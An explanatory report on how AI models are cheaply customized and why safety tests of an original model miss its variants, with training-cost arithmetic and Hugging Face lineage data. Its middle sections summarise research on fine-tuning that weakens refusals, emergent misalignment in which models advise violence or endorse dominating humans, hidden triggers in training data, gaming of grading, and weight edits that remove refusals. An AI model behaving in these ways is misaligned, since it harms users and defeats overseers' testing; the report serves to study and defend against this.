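# Cheap customization of AI models and the problem of tracking the variants

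## How a model is customized, by whom, and at what cost

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Only a few organisations have the money and hardware to train such a model from scratch. Most others adapt a finished model. For example, a clinic may want summaries of doctors' visits in a fixed format, and a shop may want a chatbot that discusses only its own products. This customization ranges from writing a paragraph of instructions to retraining every weight. Each result is a variant, a version that behaves differently from the model its original developer tested.

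### From the original developer to the final deployer

The upstream developer is the organisation that trained the original model, such as OpenAI for GPT, Meta for Llama or Anthropic for Claude. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a model that someone else trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" and defines it broadly to include both people who alter a model's weights and people who build software around a model that changes what it can do.

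Other parties may handle a model between the modifier and the people who use it. A redistributor repackages and republishes a model without retraining it. An application builder combines a model with instructions, documents and an interface to make a product. A deployer puts the model or product to use, as a hospital does when its doctors dictate to it. Hubs such as Hugging Face, where people share model files, and cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock connect these parties.

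One organisation often fills several of these roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models and also runs a store for other people's versions of them. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its own cloud and sets its own timetable. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its Foundry blog, Microsoft offered current customers further training of two ageing OpenAI models that nobody else would still fine-tune. According to the post, hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through their customized versions. The modifiers range from hobbyists and academics to multinationals, and Williams and colleagues attribute their number to how little capital they need. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, grew from a little over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year.

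*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical product of such a chain, an app that transcribes and summarizes medical appointments. One organisation trains the language model, and the app's developer trains it further on records from two unrelated hospitals. The app therefore has at least four contributors, not counting the suppliers of computing power. The paper represents the chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a point and each arrow marks an input. The owner of a model or dataset usually knows its direct inputs, and perhaps the inputs to those, but rarely the whole graph.

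Gaps in that knowledge can do harm. Suppose one hospital's records draw on a collection that the original developer had already used in training. The app's developer sees only two separate suppliers and will not know that the model was already trained on some of this material. The model may then be overconfident on those cases, and nobody in the chain has a reason to check for it. The app's developer also cannot recover the history by examining the finished product, because training blends the ingredients into something Hopkins and colleagues compare to soup.

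### Hosted and open-weight models

How much each party can see depends mostly on where the weights are. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, usually through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A modifier uploads instructions or training examples, and the provider stores the resulting variant and returns its answers but never the weights. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the provider can therefore monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The modifier depends on decisions it cannot inspect. An update by the provider may break the modifier's product, and the modifier may have no way to undo the damage.

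An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Toh and Jain write that the developer loses control over each downloaded copy. Someone can retrain the copy, combine it with other models, compress it, connect it to tools and publish the result without the developer's knowledge, because there is no channel for reporting changes back.

Open weights do give modifiers and hosts more visibility into their own copies, though. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier who holds the weights may be better placed to find and fix problems in its variant than one who trained through an API. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers for paying customers can also see how that copy is used, even if the upstream developer sees nothing.

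| Role | With a hosted model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | If it is also the host: instructions, training files and answers that cross its servers | Only what others choose to publish or report |
| Downstream modifier | Its own data and the variant's answers | The weights as well, though seldom the original training data |
| Redistributor | No weights to republish; it can only resell access | The files it repackages and any record attached to them |
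| Application builder | Its own instructions, documents, tools and logs | The same, plus the weights if it runs the model itself |
| Deployer | The product's behaviour and its supplier's assurances | The same; with the files in hand it can also inspect the weights |

### Instructions, documents and tools

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg arrange the methods of customization on a scale from light to heavy. At the light end, the weights do not change. The most common tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a deployer places before every conversation. The application joins the system prompt to the user's message, and the model processes the two as one text. A few sentences can set a tone, assign a persona or rule out subjects. Deleting them restores the original behaviour, so a variant of this kind can appear and vanish within seconds without leaving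 a model file. Deployers can also adjust settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is.

In retrieval, a search program finds passages that seem relevant to a question in a chosen collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from a company's manuals, for example, without being trained on them. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that draws on outdated manuals and so endangers the workers who follow it. In such a case, the weights and system prompt may be the same as when the assistant was tested, but the manuals no longer describe the machine. OpenAI's custom GPTs let people set up both instructions and retrieval by filling in a form, without programming.

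A builder can extend a model further by letting it call a search engine or run code, and by writing a surrounding program, known as scaffolding, that feeds the model's output back to it as new input until a task is done. Together, these turn a chatbot into an agent. The builder pays for engineering time and longer inputs, and the gains can be large. In 2023, Tom Davidson and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, measured how much extra training computation would have brought the same improvement on benchmarks. For most of the techniques they studied, which included tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, it was more than five times the original amount, and for many it was more than twenty times.

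### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset. Whoever is customizing the model collects examples of the behaviour they want, typically requests paired with good answers. A training program has the model predict each answer token by token, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

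Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The main difficulty is memory, because the program has to store the direction of each weight's next change and running averages of its earlier changes, along with the weight itself. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that full fine-tuning needs roughly ten times as many processors as running the same model. Fine-tuning this way produces a complete new copy of the model, as big as the original.

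Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way around most of this. Their method, low-rank adaptation, rests on a guess that experiments have largely borne out: the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model. A language model consists mainly of large matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which it multiplies its input. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds a correction, itself the product of two thin matrices:

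W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Training adjusts A and B and nothing else. B starts out filled with zeros, so that BA is zero and the variant begins as an exact double of the original. (Most programs also multiply BA by a constant, which sets the strength of the correction.)

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two sides, and uses these same dimensions as its example. Rank 8 is also used in practice. Baseten (2025), a company that serves models for others, trained adapters to write up clinical visits. Those of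 rank 8 and above kept pace with full fine-tuning up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind.

Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This shrank the file that must be kept for each customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions would then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

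A modifier can keep the finished LoRA adapter as a separate file. One server can then hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters, and apply a different adapter to each request. The modifier can instead add the correction to the original weights W and publish the result, W', which looks like any other full-size model. Anyone who has W can subtract it from W' to recover the correction, but someone who has only W' cannot, and may not notice that an adapter was involved.

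Researchers have only partly settled whether LoRA, the cheaper method, produces the same model as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 and found no loss against full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets that customization usually involves, provided the adapter covered all the layers. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which govern how tokens influence one another. Very large datasets exceeded the adapter's capacity, and LoRA performed worse when training processed many examples per step. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues examined the weights and found that the two methods change them in structurally different ways. Two variants may therefore perform equally well on the task they were customized for but behave differently on others.

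### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning is useful for skills that are easier to check than to demonstrate. Whoever is customizing the model supplies problems and a grader, which can be a program that compares a final number with the right answer. The model generates several attempts at each problem, the grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

An adapter trained by reinforcement learning can be very small, because scoring an attempt as right or wrong provides only about one bit of information, however long the attempt. In one Thinking Machines experiment, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems provided about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on a model with 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters in which to store them, and rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is still among the more expensive ways to customize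 a model, because someone has to pay to generate the 320,000 attempts, many of them thousands of tokens long.

### Merging, quantization and distillation

Three more operations turn one model into another without teaching it from new examples in the ordinary way.

Merging combines the weights of several models. In the simplest version a program takes two models of identical shape and averages them number by number. It needs no training data and hardly any computing, and the offspring has two parents, each of which may be a variant already. (Practitioners also say "merge" for adding an adapter into its base model.)

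Quantization stores weights at lower precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which calls for a workstation card, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Redistributors who quantize a model usually want to preserve its behaviour, but rounding changes every weight slightly, and this changes some of the model's answers.

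Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hacker and Holweg put it at the top of their scale, as a way to make a small model that imitates a large one. It requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so it also works on hosted models. If a derivative is a variant whose weights descend from another model's, the student is not a derivative of its teacher, though it may well be a derivative of a third model from which its training began.

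### The arithmetic of a training run

One rule of thumb gives the computation of a training run. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and training takes about 6 of them per parameter per token:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition in the forward pass, two carry the error back through the network, and two compute how the parameter should change. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, perhaps two or three thousand examples repeated a few times, therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP.

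An H100, the Nvidia processor that many cloud companies rent out, can sustain around 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a well-organised run, about 40% of its advertised peak. The job, about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, therefore takes 20 minutes and costs $1 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

The figure is an upper estimate for a LoRA run. Because the original weights stay fixed, the program can skip nearly all of the last two operations and do about four instead of six. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, gives the same proportion, about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. That would reduce the dollar to about 67 cents, but a set-up that leaves the processor idle half the time would cancel the saving.

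Beam, a company that rents out processors, has published a similar estimate. Huynh (2026), writing for Beam in *Tinker Model Pricing*, calculates that an older A100 processor, at Beam's own rate of $1.30 an hour, trains an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 14 million tokens per hour. That is $0.09 per million tokens, or 93 cents for the run above. At the $2.09 an hour that Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed for an A100 in November 2026, the same run would cost about $1.50.

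### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The run takes 20 minutes in any year, so its price rises and falls with the rental price of an H100. The figures up to March 2026 come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from many suppliers and gives the big clouds the most weight. The two October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the last is a single company's list price, so the rows are not strictly one series.

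| Date | H100 rent per hour | Cost of the 20-minute run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.21 | SemiAnalysis |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $1.93 | SemiAnalysis |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.20 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $0.93 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026, completed rentals | $2.74 | $0.91 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026, median advertised | $3.53 | $1.18 | EconoTimes |
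| November 2026, H100 SXM list price | $4.39 | $1.46 | Runpod |

GPU rents more than halved between 2023 and the middle of 2025. Since then they have stopped falling, and by some measures they have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a rise of 40% in the spring of 2026 and attributed it to surging demand for AI services. Three dollars an hour remains a fair assumption for late 2026, though a customer who needs a dedicated machine immediately may pay 50% more. These changes hardly matter for a run this small, which cost little more than two dollars even at the 2023 rent. Toh and Jain recount that by that year researchers had already removed the safety training from a large open-weight model for under $200.

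The larger change after 2023 was in how much skill a modifier needs. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and now plans to close the service to new jobs in January 2027. Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a fine-tuning service for open-weight models, in October 2025. Customers write the training loop and supply the data, and the company runs the training on its own clusters. The service assigns hardware to each job and recovers from errors automatically (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By December, Tinker offered Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Few modifiers could have assembled the hardware to fine-tune a model that large on their own.

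Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, which lets many customers share one copy of a base model, and it charges by the token. It was free for its first weeks and began charging in November 2025. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, the price of a million training tokens rose from $0.40 to $0.44 in July 2026. Huynh reports that the company blamed computing costs. At the new price, the example run costs $4.40, four or five times the cost of renting a processor alone, but the customer doesn't have to keep a processor busy. Customers can export the trained adapter and run it anywhere.

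Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most expensive model to train in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, a price list from the second half of 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token. Training costs $32 per million tokens, so training on 10 million costs $320, which a private person can put on a credit card. The rule of six, applied to the 104 billion, would predict about $13 of processor time, but it counts only arithmetic. All 2.8 trillion weights also have to sit in memory during the run, and even at one byte per weight that takes 35 processors of 80 gigabytes each. The listed rate also covers training on very long texts, which costs more per token.

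A system prompt costs very little. Tinker charges $0.195 per million tokens for input to Qwen3-8B, and $0.039 for recently processed input held in a cache. A system prompt of 1,000 tokens, well over a page, adds two hundredths of a cent each time the model processes it, or a fifth of that from the cache. Even on Kimi K3.1 Pro, it adds 0.6 cents. This charge recurs with each use, while someone who trains a model pays for the training once. But the model would have to process the cached prompt some 113,000 times for the charges to equal the $4.40 cost of the small training run, so a deployer with modest traffic has little financial reason to train anything.

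### Costs outside the run

The price of a run covers the computing for one successful attempt, but modifiers seldom get everything right the first time. Huynh mentions a published tutorial for Qwen3-8B that made four passes over 7,244 examples. Its author used about $25 of credit, including failed runs.

Collecting, labelling and cleaning the training examples is often the largest expense, and it is also the least predictable. A company with years of well-kept support tickets already has most of its dataset. A clinic that needs doctors to write a thousand example summaries will pay far more for their time than for computing, unless it has a stronger model write the summaries instead.

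Evaluation also combines cheap computing with expensive human judgement. At Tinker's price of $0.60 per million generated tokens, generating a thousand test answers of a thousand tokens each costs 60 cents, but someone competent then has to read them. Hacker and Holweg want the upstream developer to test the model generally and the customizer to test the variant in the setting where it will be used. The second round therefore falls to the party that has usually spent the least.

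Serving the variant can cost far more than all the earlier steps. Running it on its own H100 at $3 an hour costs $2,160 for 30 days of continuous use, about two thousand times the cost of the example run. But when a server keeps one base model in memory and swaps adapters between requests, each additional variant needs little more than storage, for which Tinker charges ten cents per gigabyte per month.

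## Why tests of the original model do not cover its variants

A safety evaluation sends a fixed set of prompts to a model and scores the answers. Some prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse, some are harmless requests that it should answer, and some are open questions that might draw a hostile or dishonest reply. The scorer is usually another language model, which researchers call a judge, or a guard if it only sorts answers into safe and unsafe. The result is a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. It measures how one set of weights responded to those prompts under the conditions of the test.

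How a model is used can affect its safety even when its weights stay the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models called directly with the same models inside several kinds of scaffolding. One kind, a simple program that divided each task into parts, sent them to the model separately and combined the answers, led to roughly one extra safety failure in every 14 cases across the paper's four benchmarks. An application builder who relies on the developer's tests of the bare model has therefore not tested the product.

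The judge's instructions matter too. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge scored the same models under 12 versions of its instructions, and the harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of the spread came from rephrasing alone. A modifier that compares its own score for a variant with the published score for the original could find a large difference where there is none, or miss a real one, so it has to put both models through the same test.

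### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights. An ordinary fine-tuning run adjusts those weights only to reduce the model's errors on the new examples, not to preserve its refusals. Because the refusals depend on the same weights, they can weaken in the process.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on a second collection,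 Dolly, weakened refusals somewhat less. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones show the same effect. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on harmless data in nine languages. For some combinations of training and test language, the models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before. General capability scores did not predict this increase.

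In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) studied Tiny Aya Global, a small model with 3.35 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, and then sent the model 291 harmful requests in each language. The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while they detected no change in English. The Korean share still rose to about 18% when they left Korean out of the training set, so bad Korean training data was not the cause. A business that tested such a variant only in English would have missed most of the damage.

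The guard's measurement overstated the damage, though. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them, and all three found a rise only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's. One author, also reading blind, found none. The guard also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the variant's answers to harmless Korean prompts, so its flags probably reflected, in part, a change of style.

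In a control experiment, Nikkumbh and colleagues changed the original weights at random, by as much as the fine-tuning had changed them, and the Korean rate hardly changed. The size of a change therefore does not reliably predict its effect, and someone who modifies a model cannot assume that a small adapter has left its behaviour the same.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also introduce harmful behaviour unrelated to the task being trained. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including advice to use violence and statements in favour of dominating humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the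 same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a class.

The first demonstration used eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and compared each model trained on flawed code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned. But of 12 open-weight models, only two became misaligned in both of two training runs, and three more did so in one run. The two that did so in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters.

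Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of its task. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Stopping early did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice, which is much closer in content to questions about harm. All 12 of those models became misaligned early in training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that preserved broader behaviour better while learning the task equally well.

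Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the widest comparison, with eight open-weight models and 13 training sets. They scored eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items, and left out items from the field on which the model had been trained. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r' the rate afterwards, their measure is

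shift = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

Zero means no change, and 1 means every scored answer now shows the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models in the group, so newer models may be more resistant to this training. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapter changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect on it for that reason.

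Model size did not predict the shift in this group, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters. Ministral's result also shows that small models are not always safe, although the model lost general ability too, which may account for part of its score.

A single overall rate can hide much of this. Models trained on flawed code averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, but their shift in discrimination was 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of variants with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20.

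Researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads in this way, and seemingly trivial features of the data change the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training data, but not the content, made the effect stronger or weaker. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a few good examples. This was mostly due to a difference in the length of the answers, and after removing this difference, the experimenters could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A modifier can therefore hardly predict what its own data will do from a published experiment on similar data.

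### Behaviour that appears only under certain prompts

Modifiers are more likely to train a model on a large, mostly sound dataset that contains some flawed code than on flawed code alone. The sound examples do not necessarily cancel the effect of the flawed ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% flawed code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the coding tasks, the rate rose to 22.3%.

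The cue need not be technical. Another GPT-4o variant was trained on recipes, a fifth of which involved fish, and those fish recipes contained something poisonous. The variant gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues took a model trained entirely on flawed code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned. Its answers to the standard questions showed almost none of this misalignment.

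In these experiments the bad data was harmful by itself, and the good data confined the harm to certain prompts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the bad data did almost nothing until someone added good data. In their main example, the unwanted trait was answering in German, which is harmless. They instructed a model to speak German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

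Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the first dataset, every example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the name, so training cannot tell which of the two goes with German, and attributes it mostly to the task. The added examples show the task without German, which leaves the name. In their formula, the share of the trait that the new model shows when it sees the name is

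L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂))

Here n₁ is the number of tainted examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the tainted ones. The constant a is the resistance to attaching the trait to the task, and c is the resistance to attaching it to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 tainted examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives 1/1.315, or 76%. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but they are weak evidence for the formula because the constants were chosen for illustration. The formula also reproduces the finding that unrelated clean data (q near 0) does not promote the trait.

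The effect extends to misalignment, though more weakly. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant games the grading of a task, under a system prompt that told it to aim only for the grade. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of answers under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When the training mixture was 80% clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one. The models were small and the datasets artificial, but a company could still try out a purchased dataset, see no ill effect, add its own clean records and get a variant that the trial did not cover. Services that screen training files one by one have the same problem.

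### Edited, quantized and merged models

Some people remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, and offer the result as otherwise unchanged. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether anything else had changed by comparing the official versions of two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with edited versions from a single publisher. Each model received the same analysts' briefs on 60 Warsaw stocks in each of 18 weeks. It predicted whether each stock would next move up or down five times per week, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model.

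The official models completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so the editing had no refusals to remove. Yet the edited Gemma called "up" 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. None of the four models could predict the market. Both edited models wrote longer justifications with fewer words of doubt. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma, a tiny but statistically significant drop.

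Qwen's ability to follow instructions was identical before and after the edit, so a decline in that ability does not explain the shifts. The experiment covers one publisher's edits, one task in Polish and one period in which the market mostly rose, so it does not show how far the optimism extends beyond stock-picking. A standard safety test would not have measured this optimism.

The edited Gemma that Fafuła tested came with an outdated chat template, the small file that arranges messages into the text a model receives. This garbled the system prompt, so he discarded the run and repeated it with the official template. An earlier pilot had used quantized (compressed) models prepared with two different tools. A model's five calls on the same stock disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the unquantized models, and the cleaner experiment did not reproduce the pilot's main finding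 about confidence. The pilot also used a more complicated prompt, so it is unclear how much of the instability came from quantization. Still, the pilot shows that results for a full-precision model need not hold for the compressed copy that many people download.

In the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues, random changes hardly affected the refusals. This offers some indirect reassurance about quantization, because rounding errors resemble random changes more than trained ones. But rounding errors are not truly random, and their size depends on the method and the number of bits.

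The same experiment is also relevant to merging. Nikkumbh and colleagues applied their adapter at a quarter of its strength, which is equivalent to averaging the weights of the original model and the variant in a three-to-one ratio. The guard-flagged rate in Korean rose by 4.0 points, about a third of the full effect, with no detectable loss of general performance. After they subtracted the guard's reaction to harmless prompts, the remaining rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Merging a variant with its original model therefore seems to reduce the damage. The effect of merging two variants trained for different purposes is harder to predict, because neither variant's tests covered the merged weights.

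### How often variants stay close to the original

Much fine-tuning does little harm. For 12 of their 13 training sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, using identical settings, and the shifts were near zero. Qi and Nikkumbh both found losses after harmless training, but the settings differed. Domingues and colleagues made one pass through the training data at a low learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights, while Nikkumbh and colleagues made three passes at a higher rate. Qi and colleagues had already noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples made the losses worse. Careful training probably prevents much of the damage, though the experiments also used different models and tests.

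None of this gives a rate for the variants that people actually publish, because that would require a random sample. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined 14 models from two small families on Hugging Face, but it favoured popular and varied models and deliberately included some whose makers had removed the safeguards.

Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helps, within limits. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, the harmful rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still above the original 5.5%, and adding more examples did not reliably lower it further. Nikkumbh and colleagues came closer to restoring the original model's safety by using 47 of its own refusals, each repeated five times. In two runs, the guard-flagged rate in Korean fell to 6.2%, compared with 5.2% for the original. However, the model also refused about 15% of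 harmless English requests, up from 9.6%. The refusals came from the same benchmark as the test questions, which may make the result look better than it is.

### Tests that a modifier could repeat

Repeating the basic tests costs very little in computing. One round by Nikkumbh and colleagues used 2,463 prompts in four languages, covering harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary tasks, with 935,000 tokens of input and 473,000 of output. At Tinker's prices for Qwen3-8B, that round would cost about 47 cents for one model, or 93 cents for the original and the variant, plus a little for the guard. The full set by Domingues and colleagues, with up to ten answers to each of 3,202 items, would cost around $5 at 250 tokens per answer, not counting the two judges.

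Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend testing in every language the variant will serve, including those missing from the training data, and scoring harmless prompts with the same guard. The findings on scaffolding support running the tests inside the finished product, with its real system prompt and tools. A modifier can also ask the open questions twice, once plainly and once in the style of its own training data, to check for the conditional behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found.

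If a test reveals a problem, whoever modified the model can go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Customers of a hosted service may not have that option. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get checkpoints from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they lowered the learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance.

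Human reading is again the larger expense. Two of the Korean readers each compared the original's and the variant's answers to 150 prompts, reading 300 answers in all. At a minute per answer, that takes each native speaker five hours for one language, and this reading is the only check on the guard.

No such budget is large enough to find hidden triggers. If a variant reacts to the name "Michael", testing that name will reveal the reaction, but only someone who knows the training data has a reason to try it. A modifier who started from someone else's variant seldom knows what data that variant was trained on.

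## How many variants exist and how they spread

Hugging Face, the largest public hub for model files, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page on 28 October 2026 and 3,265,679 by 23 November. It had a little over 2.6 million at the end of February, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), so it has gained roughly 2,500 models a day since then. The first million took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second took 335, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025).

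The total counts repositories, which are folders of files with their own pages, rather than variants. It includes original models as well as derivatives, and models for images, speech and classification as well as language. Two repositories can also hold the same weights. Most repositories have few downloads. In August 2025, the hub had 1.88 million models, of which only 851,000 had ever reached 200 downloads. Those 851,000 accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

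### Family trees

Anyone who publishes a derivative on Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent and say whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the tags of 1.86 million models to build family trees.

One of these trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies descend directly from the original. Only two of those 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants, so the remaining 128 models all descend from one or the other. One of the two has many more descendants, and a flaw in that model could have reached dozens of later models whose makers had never heard of it. Quantized copies and adapters have descendants far less often than fine-tunes do.

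Of 320,065 links between parent and child models, 14.98%, or about 48,000, involved a change of licence. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if the changes were random. Company licences with conditions, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, are near the start of the order, and permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 come later.

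Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and forbids uses such as generating pornography. When a Gemma derivative changes licence, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Anyone who downloads that derivative may never learn of the restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern, since Apache 2.0 and MIT are also the most common licences on the hub.

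Documentation also shrinks from parent to derivative. A model card is a publisher's description of a model's use, performance and risks. About two thirds of the models had one, with a median length of roughly 240 words. Where both parent and child had a card, the parent's was about twice as long, and around 30% of derivatives had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card does no harm if it refers readers to a full one for the parent, but the parent's card cannot describe what the modifier changed.

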